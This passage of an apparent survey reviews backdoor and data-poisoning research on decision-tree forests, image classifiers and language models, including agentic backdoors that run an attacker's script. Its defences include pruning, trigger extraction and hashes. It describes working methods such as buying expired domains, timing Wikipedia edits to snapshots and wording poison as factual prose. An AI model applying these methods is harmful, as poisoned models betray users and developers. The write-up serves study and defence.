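
The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most tests on five datasets and four models. One of the models was XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The attacker had access to the whole training set and could change labels.

An attacker who cannot change labels has to rely on clean-label poisoning, which Severi, Meyer and colleagues studied in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2021). Their attacker puts the trigger only into harmless files, which antivirus software correctly labels as harmless. The attacker chooses which features to alter using a technique for explaining which features drive a model's decisions. A classifier trained on these files comes to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, and the attacker later adds the trigger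 to malware. The attack worked on both a boosted-tree classifier and a neural network. This result is more worrying than the loan example because the poisoned files are real files with correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

### Writing a rule straight into a forest

Someone who runs the training or holds the finished model can force the pattern into the model instead of relying on the learning program to pick it up. *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2020) tests two ways of doing this. Both plant a rule of the form "if these features have values in these ranges, give this answer", much like a rule in an expert system.

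The first method adds examples to the training data. The program trains a tree and lists every path that an input with the trigger could follow to an answer other than the one the attacker wants. For each such path, it takes a training example that follows that path, changes the relevant features to the trigger's values, labels it with the attacker's answer and adds the result to the data. It then retrains the tree and repeats the process until no such path is left. One or two added examples per path were usually enough.

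The second way is to edit the saved tree. At a chosen point on each path, the attacker inserts two tests that together check whether a feature lies in a narrow range. If it does, the input goes to a new leaf that gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it continues as before. In the lender's original tree, the attacker could insert a test just above the "refuse" leaf that checks for the code. This would produce the same tree as the ten fake cases did, without adding any fake cases to the training data.

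In a forest, the attacker needs to alter only a bare majority of the trees, such as 101 out of 200. The attacker can also divide the trigger among the altered trees, so that each checks only one of the trigger's conditions. An ordinary input that meets one condition then makes a few trees give the wrong output, but usually too few to decide the vote. An input with the full trigger makes all the altered trees give the wrong output.

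Huang and colleagues tested both methods on forests for six datasets, with 20 random triggers for each. The planted rule worked on every triggered input, and average clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. For the digits, the first method needed an average of about 2,500 added examples per tree and over four hours of computing. The second edited about three paths per tree and took half an hour. Editing was also more reliable for planting several rules at once. With nine rules in a forest that diagnoses faults in electric motors, the added examples worked on 89% of triggered inputs and the edits on all of them.

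These experiments show what an insider, a hired training service or a distributor of models could do, but not what an outsider could do by contributing data. This is true even of the first method, because Huang and colleagues added their examples directly to the trees they chose, after the step in which a random forest normally draws a random sample of the data for each tree.

### Getting the rule out again

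An auditor can read every test in a forest, but finding a planted rule requires working out how the trees combine. Each input follows one path in every tree, and the forest's answer depends on all of those paths. A large forest has far too many combinations of paths to list.

Huang and colleagues proposed a shortcut that runs a batch of inputs through the forest and compares their paths with those of clean training examples that got the same answer. It flags inputs with unusual paths as suspicious. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for changes to at most three features that would send an ordinary example down one of the suspicious paths. The change found most often is probably the trigger.

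This recovered the planted conditions exactly for four of the six edited forests. For the other two, it added a condition that was not part of the trigger, but the recovered triggers still worked every time. It did less well on rules planted through added examples, where the recovered triggers worked on 52% to 100% of inputs. Retraining spreads small changes throughout a tree, so the forest probably responds to a range of similar triggers rather than just one.

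They also proved that this search is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Planting a rule, by contrast, takes time that grows only moderately with the size of the forest. They conclude that the attacker has a built-in advantage. In practice the advantage looks smaller, because extracting the rule from the edited digit forest took 8.7 hours on an ordinary PC, a computation that any company with a reason to worry could run.

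The batch of inputs is a more serious obstacle. In these tests it held 50 normal inputs and 50 that already carried the trigger. An owner who has just downloaded a forest with a dormant backdoor has no triggered inputs, so there are no unusual paths to find. The method suits an investigator who has kept the records and suspects that someone has already used the backdoor. The Liverpool group has published its software for planting and extracting such rules, with funding from the British defence ministry's research laboratory (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021, *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*).

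Comparing a tree's depth with the limit set for its training takes less work and can catch a careless editor, because the two extra tests may make the tree deeper than that limit.

### Pruning branches that honest data never use

An owner can also remove a backdoor without finding it. In the loan example, no real applicant reaches the leaf for the reference code. If the lender runs a set of trusted cases through the tree and deletes every leaf that none of them reaches, it also removes the hidden branch.

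Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, planted backdoors in random forests that detect attacks in network traffic. They imagined a security company selling a trained detector that it had secretly backdoored. The trigger was a slight variation in a technical field that normally stays constant throughout a connection. Both forests let through every attack that carried the trigger, and were at least 99% accurate on ordinary traffic.

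The defence removes the least-used leaves first. Its most developed version considers only leaves that classify traffic as harmless, on the assumption that an attacker wants attacks to look harmless. When leaves are equally used, it removes those nearer the top of the tree first, because a simple planted rule needs few tests.

On one dataset, this brought the backdoor's success close to zero. Accuracy was still well above 99% after 90% of the leaves had been removed, and the method worked even with a hundredth of the trusted data. Judging from the other reported scores, only about 3% of the connections in this dataset were attacks, so a detector that called everything harmless would be about 97% accurate, which makes the accuracy figure a little less impressive.

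On the other dataset, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time after pruning. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to the 965 connections in that dataset in which the field varied naturally, compared with 7 in the first. Some legitimate traffic used the same leaves as the backdoor, so pruning did not remove them. An attacker who expected pruning could help the backdoor survive by choosing a trigger that legitimate cases occasionally contain, though the model would then make a few errors on those cases.

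Pruning failed almost completely in the Liverpool experiments. Huang and colleagues used an older procedure, developed to simplify trees, that cuts off a whole branch if doing so does not hurt accuracy on clean data. Afterwards the trigger still worked every time in the edited forests, and on 89% to 100% of inputs in the forests trained with added examples. The two groups' results probably differ because the older procedure cannot remove an edit high up in a tree without also losing the large, useful branch beneath it, whereas deleting a single unused leaf would leave that branch in place. But the groups used different data and triggers, and neither tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether leaf-by-leaf pruning would have removed the Liverpool edits.

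Bachl and colleagues planted the same backdoor in a neural network, where the equivalent of an unused leaf is a neuron that ordinary traffic seldom activates. Removing such neurons did not weaken the backdoor at all. They also measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the presence of the trigger, and found that most neurons contributed to both the backdoor and the network's normal operation.

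## Experiments on image classifiers

### Why a network learns a trigger

The lender's decision tree gained a branch for the reference code because the code separated answers that income could not. A neural network learns a trigger for a similar reason. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average error over all the examples, and poisoned examples count towards that average like any others. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) write the quantity that training minimises as the sum of the error on the clean examples and the error on the poisoned ones. The error on the poisoned examples is easy to reduce if they all contain the same pattern and have the same label, and no clean example contains the pattern.

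The two-parameter spam filter described earlier can illustrate this with a third input, which is 1 if the email contains a certain rare word and 0 if it doesn't. The parameter for this input starts at 0. An attacker adds a spam email with two links from a stranger, includes the word, and labels the email "legitimate". If the first two parameters are 0.3 and 0.15, the email scores 0.75, but the target score for a legitimate email is 0. Training therefore lowers the three parameters to 0.15, 0.075 and −0.075.

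Ordinary spam then pushes the first two parameters back up. It can't move the third, because each change is proportional to the parameter's input, which is 0 in every email without the word. Only the poisoned emails affect the third parameter, and they push it down until it settles at −1. By then an ordinary spam email with two links from a stranger scores 1, and the same email with the word scores 0.

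An image network has no ready-made input for the trigger, so it has to learn to detect one from the pixels, which image networks are good at. Wenger and colleagues also found that networks learned the backdoor at the same step sizes that worked well for the ordinary task, so a developer probably couldn't avoid a backdoor by tuning the step size.

### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts the result if it scores well on the customer's own test images. They started with handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, relabeled the copies and added them to the training data. That corner is always dark in the original images.

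They repeated the experiment for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Every time, the network labeled more than 99.9% of triggered images as the digit the attacker chose, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training data.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The network had to find the signs in a street scene and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Gu and colleagues pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The three backdoored networks misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images.

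The averages don't show all the damage. With the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed the drop, but only with an unpoisoned network for comparison.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, so it shows that a real object can trigger the backdoor but not how reliably.

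The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a customer retrains the network for another task. The researchers took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs, kept the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retrained the last three layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. The trigger also lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by 2.5 points, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 of the 13 points lost. In the networks for American signs, a backdoor designed to cause random errors had cut accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%, so retraining removed most of the effect.

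An attacker can restore some of the backdoor's effect after retraining by editing the model before handing it over. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20, and the retrained network's accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The often-quoted drop of 25% comes from this strengthened version. The neurons in Bachl and colleagues' traffic detector did not form such distinct groups, so an auditor can't count on finding a few neurons responsible for a backdoor.

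### How few images are enough

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the network's design or the other training images and can only add a few labelled images to the dataset, as a dishonest member of the data team might. The dataset held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos.

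The simplest attack added five copies of one person's photograph to the training data, each with slight random noise and labelled with another person's name. In all ten runs, the trained network identified the photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the other person. The noise changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the network only had to memorise one picture. The result therefore doesn't show that the attack would work on a camera at a door, where the attacker would look different each time.

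A backdoor is more useful to an attacker if it responds to an object that anyone can wear. Chen and colleagues pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and labeled them all with the same name. After training on these images, the network gave that name to about 90% of faces with the sunglasses, while its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed near the clean model's 97.8%. Different glasses never set off the backdoor, so a tester who tried on a few other pairs would have missed it.

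The choice of object made a large difference when the attacker tried to hide it from reviewers. With the glasses pasted in at 20% opacity, 57 images were still enough for the attack to work with purple sunglasses, but with large black frames it succeeded only 7.25% of the time. The frames cover less of the face, which probably makes them harder for the model to learn. With 577 images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with every pair of glasses.

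This result is famous because the 57 poisoned images made up only about 0.01% of the collection. But all 57 were labeled with one person's name, and the average person had only about 470 images, so the poison made up roughly a tenth of the training images labeled with that name. For someone with 100 images, it would have made up more than a third.

### Poison with correct labels

A reviewer who compared each image with its label could have caught all the poison described so far, because a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is plainly wrong. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues designed poison that passes this check. It has no trigger, and the attacker wants the network to label one particular image, such as a photograph of a fish, as a dog.

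The method depends on the list of numbers, called features, that a network computes from an image just before its final decision. Write *f*(*x*) for the features of an image *x*, *t* for the fish and *b* for an ordinary photograph of a dog. The attacker searches for the image *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖².

The first term is small when the network's features for *x* are close to those of the fish. The second is small when the pixels of *x* are close to those of the dog, and *β* sets its weight. The resulting image looks like a dog to a person, but the network represents it much like the fish.

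Anyone who checks the labels will correctly call this poisoned image a dog, so the attacker can leave it on the web for someone else to collect and label. Training shifts the network's boundary between dogs and fish to put the image on the dog side. The real fish photograph lies next to the poisoned image in the network's feature space, so it ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. In 1,099 experiments, each with a different target, one poisoned image among about 1,800 succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. It was possible here because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

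A single poisoned image no longer worked when all the layers of a different network were retrained. The early layers changed so that the poison's features looked like those of its labelled class again, while the target's features stayed the same. In this setting, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and worked about 60% of the time.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) later repeated several attacks under the same conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. The Shafahi method succeeded 92% of the time in a setup close to one of the original ones. It succeeded 51% of the time with a more common training procedure and the standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images. When the target image was mirrored, the success rate was 7%.

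In their benchmark, the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 500 poisoned images included. The Shafahi method succeeded in 1.33% of attempts. Two clean-label attacks that do use a trigger succeeded in 1% and 2.67% of attempts, down from 86% and 69% in their original setups. Training from scratch may not explain the whole drop, because the benchmark also limited how much the attacker could alter each image. That limit is fair, because some of the supposedly clean images in earlier work were visibly distorted, including a cat that had become unrecognisable, and a human reviewer would have had good reason to remove them.

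A newer attack, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), did much better. Each training example shifts a model's parameters in some direction. The attacker calculates the direction in which a mislabelled copy of the target would shift them, then slightly alters correctly labelled images until together they shift the parameters in the same direction. Training on those images therefore has much the same effect as training on the false label.

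"Witches' Brew" reports the first successful clean-label poisoning attack on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, altering only 0.1% of the images. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the method worked 26% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 32% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Clean-label poisoning of a network trained from scratch is therefore possible, but an attacker who needs one particular mistake would fail more often than not.

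### Triggers in front of a camera

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) describes a network whose trigger was a small square in the image. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. A trigger like this would be unreliable as a real sticker, because the sticker would not appear in exactly the same pixels in every photograph.

Training on photographs of real objects largely solves this problem. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They mislabelled some of the photographs that included an object and used them to train face-recognition networks. On one network, with 25% of the training data poisoned, six of the objects caused the intended misidentification at least 98% of the time.

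Earrings were the exception, with a success rate of 69%. The networks relied mainly on the centre of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. On another network design, the backdoors for most of the objects cut accuracy on clean images from 100% to between 90% and 94%, a drop that might make a careful customer suspicious.

Changes in distance and lighting can make a physical trigger less effective. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the trigger was a T-shirt bought online, and a backdoored detector failed to detect the person wearing it. The attack worked up to 100% of the time in most conditions, even from extreme angles, but distance and lighting affected it most because they blurred or dimmed the logo. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested fixed patterns with the camera one to five metres away and at angles from 15° to 165°. Their success fell significantly as distance and angle changed, so the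 researchers trained on an object's general features instead and used a real basketball as the trigger.

The most recent of these tests, *CIS-BA* (2025), suggests that attackers can overcome much of the problem. Its trigger is based on how objects in a scene are positioned relative to one another, so the attack doesn't depend on the camera capturing a small pattern. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time in four videos with varied conditions, and about 5% less often in two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances. Six videos cover few of the conditions in which a car or security camera would operate.

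### From images to images with text

Many current systems take both pictures and text, which gives an attacker more places to put a trigger. Li and colleagues describe attacks that poison only the image-processing component, so that the attached language model describes whatever the attacker chose. An attacker can also split the trigger between a picture and a question that are each harmless alone.

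In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary word as the trigger. In their example, a shopper uploads a picture and types a request containing "T-shirt", and the search returns the product the attacker wants to sell. The attacker doesn't have to alter the shopper's input, but does have to control both the training data and the fine-tuning, as a merchant who trains his own search model would.

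A trigger that is an ordinary word also appears in clean training examples, alongside many different correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's success depended heavily on how common the word was in the clean data. This fits the explanation of why networks learn triggers, since the clean examples contradict the planted association. An attacker therefore has to balance the strength of the backdoor against how often the trigger comes up naturally. Zhang and colleagues adjust this balance by altering the poisoned pictures during training. Making a picture less informative leads the model to rely more on the word.

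All this work supports the central result of BadNets, that a network can learn a hidden trigger with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Early doubts about whether real objects can serve as triggers look weaker now than they did in 2017, when Chen and colleagues had five friends pose in real glasses and got results that varied widely from person to person. The early clean-label results have held up least well, because a single poisoned image is nearly certain to succeed only when the victim keeps most of an existing network unchanged.

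### Benchmarks, poisoning rates and access

Most of these experiments used small, fixed collections of images, and their results don't transfer easily to other data. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%, and found no consistent pattern in the success rates. A poisoning rate that works on 50,000 images may therefore be too low, or higher than necessary, for a million. Several early clean-label studies also tested only one or two pairs of classes, such as frogs and airplanes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the pairs at random, success varied widely.

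The poisoning rates are often far higher than an outsider could achieve. Gu and colleagues reported success at 10%, and Wenger and colleagues needed 15% to 25%. In a collection of a million images, a 10% rate would mean planting 100,000. Chen and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned images, but their attacker also chose the labels.

The assumption that matters most for judging the danger is how much access the attacker has. The attacker in BadNets runs the whole training process, and a company can reduce that risk by training its own models or choosing its supplier carefully. The attackers in the work of Shafahi et al. and Geiping et al. are the closest to a stranger who posts pictures online, although even they know something about the victim's network. Their attacks are also the least reliable when the victim trains from scratch.

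## Experiments that poison the pretraining data of language models

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, most of it gathered from the web. Fine-tuning, a much smaller stage, then turns the model into an assistant or other product. Anyone can publish on the web, so an outsider can try to poison the pretraining data without access to the developer's systems. The hard part is getting the poisoned text into the collection that the developer uses.

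### Expired domains and timed edits

Most of the image experiments assumed that the attacker could add examples to the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an outsider could do this.

Many large collections of captioned pictures are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive and might breach copyright. Each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired, and anyone who buys such a domain can put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

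In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 to control about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures listed in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. Carlini and colleagues bought several domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error message to every request, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time, even though the captions were unchanged.

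Their other attack poisons text from Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. But the snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace and publishes its progress, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer corrects the live article two minutes later.

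Carlini and colleagues warned the owners of all ten datasets. Six adopted a check based on hashes, short codes that are computed from a file and change if the file changes. The user's software computes the hash of each downloaded picture and compares it with the one listed in the dataset. The check also rejects pictures that an honest owner has resized. Three large datasets published after the warning still came without hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time to review them.

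The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. The closest match in the two datasets they examined was a domain speculator who had replaced the original pictures with an advertisement.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs, given that they can insert it into the training set. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they are harder to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need to control 260 million.

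Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

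The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger, and a run of random tokens. Anthropic suggests in its account of the study that an attacker could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless for reading it. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

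The measure was perplexity, which is

exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Fluent text scores low because most words are fairly predictable from the ones before, and random tokens score high. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and judged that an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

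The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. The largest model was just as easy to backdoor, although it had seen more than twenty times as much clean text.

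"Near-constant" is accurate because the results differed between model sizes. In Anthropic's graphs, the smallest model learned the backdoor latest with 250 documents and ended with about half the increase of the others. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlap. The experiment shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

Extra clean data probably helps so little because clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger. Even a hundred billion more clean tokens therefore do little to counter what the model learned from the poisoned documents, just as ordinary email could not undo the rare-word backdoor in the spam filter. However, a real network has no parameter reserved for the trigger, so clean training can still disturb the backdoor indirectly.

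### Other behaviours, and training that follows the poison

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned passages the model had trained on again predicted the attack success rate far better than the share did.

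In one set of runs, the backdoor took hold after about four batches made up entirely of poison, or some 4,000 passages rather than 250. Packing the poison this densely is inefficient, because training adjusts the model once per batch, and the backdoor seems to require a certain number of separate adjustments. Even so, the figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for every kind of backdoor.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also taught the German backdoor to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. At dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the attack success rate passed 80% with between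 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the formula that best fitted these runs, the required number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, a large step size lowered the required number of poisoned examples to 20, and a small one raised it to 90.

Training on clean data after the last poisoned example weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the attack success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been distributed, but the researchers could not identify a pattern. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the rate close to zero. If poison is scattered through the whole dataset, such a long clean stretch would rarely occur within pretraining, but the fine-tuning that follows might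 provide one.

Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers wrote examples in which someone asks a question in German and the model answers in English. Between 50 and 100 of these substantially cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 backdoor, and the full set cut the Pythia backdoor's almost to zero. A developer who did not know what the backdoor did could not target it so precisely. But safety training already targets some of the behaviours an attacker would want, such as answering dangerous requests, and backdoors that produce those behaviours may be the easiest to remove.

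### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a behavior much more harmful than producing gibberish. They targeted an agent, a language model whose output runs as commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. Because the attacker could rewrite that script at any time, one fixed command would give lasting control over what happened on the machine.

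They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Using only clean data, they then trained each model to act as an agent. They first fine-tuned it on about 150,000 example answers, many of them terminal commands, and then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers to sensitive requests. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for completing terminal tasks correctly.

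One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The attacker does not have to deliver this second trigger, because it appears when someone at that company asks the agent for help with their files.

The researchers wrote about 1,000 test requests for each trigger and ran each request 32 times. The table shows how often the agent issued the malicious command after all the clean training, both as the share of requests for which it did so at least once and as the share of all runs in which it did so.

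| Parameters | File path, 32 tries | File path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting the best of 32 tries is reasonable if many users encounter the trigger and the attacker needs to succeed with only one of them. But it overstates the risk to a single user, which is about 1 in 55 for the rare string at 4 billion parameters. If every try had that same independent chance of success, about 44% of requests would set off the backdoor at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so a minority of requests set it off repeatedly while most never did.

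Average success over three runs rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. For the file path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84% over 32 tries. The 4-billion-parameter models were more consistent, at 88% to 97%.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean one scored 58.3%. On a test of 300 ordinary requests after the later training, the poisoned models chose the right terminal program 67.2% of the time and the clean one 64.6%. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on these requests. Testing with the trigger straight after pretraining would also have been misleading, because success with the file path averaged 30% at that point and 92% after the first stage of fine-tuning. The pretrained model had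 not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, and it learned this from the clean data.

The wording of the poison greatly affected the results. In one version, the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant meets the trigger and replies with the command. In the other, they stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in prose that resembled technical notes and manuals. At 4 billion parameters, the factual statements produced the 92.7% and the conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a habit of replying, but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires. The successful poison is thus similar to a planted rule in an expert system, except that the saboteur puts it on the web and the model learns it during training.

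### Why 500,000 tokens achieved less than 420,000

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison amounted to 100 million tokens in about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tested much lower rates on a 4-billion-parameter model, with the rare string as the trigger. Over 32 tries per request, the agent issued the command for 0.8% of requests at a rate of 0.01%, and for 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005%. On single tries at the lower rate, it did so 0.07% of the time. Each rate was tested in one training run, so the higher figure with less poison is probably noise. The agent never issued the command on the same requests without the trigger.

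At a rate of 0.0005%, Hu and colleagues poisoned 500,000 of 100 billion tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Those 250 documents reliably made every model up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost never worked at this rate.

Producing gibberish is easier than running the attacker's script. Any stream of random tokens counts as gibberish, so the model only has to abandon its usual predictions. To run the script, it has to reproduce one web address exactly, inside a working command, in reply to a request about something else. Souly and colleagues tested their models during and at the end of pretraining, on passages much like the poisoned documents, whereas Hu and colleagues tested theirs after three more stages of clean training, in a conversation format that did not appear in the poisoned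 data.

Hu and colleagues also trained five models with exactly 250 poisoned documents, and the attack's success rate was zero on all five. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents. At about 200 tokens each, their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used.

It remains unclear whether the success of this harder attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. In the main experiment, all three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given number of documents was always the same share. The smaller experiments separated the two by giving each model a dataset suited to its size. With 50,000 documents carrying the rare string, success over 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. This pattern fits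 neither explanation, and with one run per size it may mean very little.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, half a million might still be enough for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, but the attacker would need about 50 million if it depends on their share of the training data.

### False claims without a trigger

An attacker can make a model spread falsehoods without planting a backdoor. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by a language model. Replacing just 0.001% of the tokens made the trained models more likely to give harmful medical answers. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a hospital could not have detected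 the poisoning from those scores.

Those tests consist mostly of examination questions with fixed answers, and a model can choose the right option and still repeat a falsehood when it writes freely. The researchers therefore used a program that compares medical statements in the model's output with a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and treatments. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Such a database resembles the knowledge base of an expert system, and it can help only in fields where someone has already written down the accepted facts.

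In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted milder claims, such as that one car maker is better than another, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to two sentences that were identical except for the names. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's brand in 52.5% of comparisons. This rose to 71.5% when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, and to 63.7% when only 0.001% were.

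Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. At the 0.1% rate, the advantage over a clean model of the same size fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

Larger models therefore lost more of the poison in this experiment but less of it in the one with agents. *Sleeper Agents*, a study of backdoors planted during fine-tuning, also found that larger models retain them better. The most likely explanation is that clean conversations seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them leaves the backdoor largely intact. A preference between brands affects answers to ordinary questions, so later training on ordinary conversations can shift it. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

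### Poison that a search cannot find

A developer who suspects a particular backdoor could search the training data for its trigger or its output. Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this search can find nothing. They made language models learn a secret answer to a secret prompt without including either in the training data.

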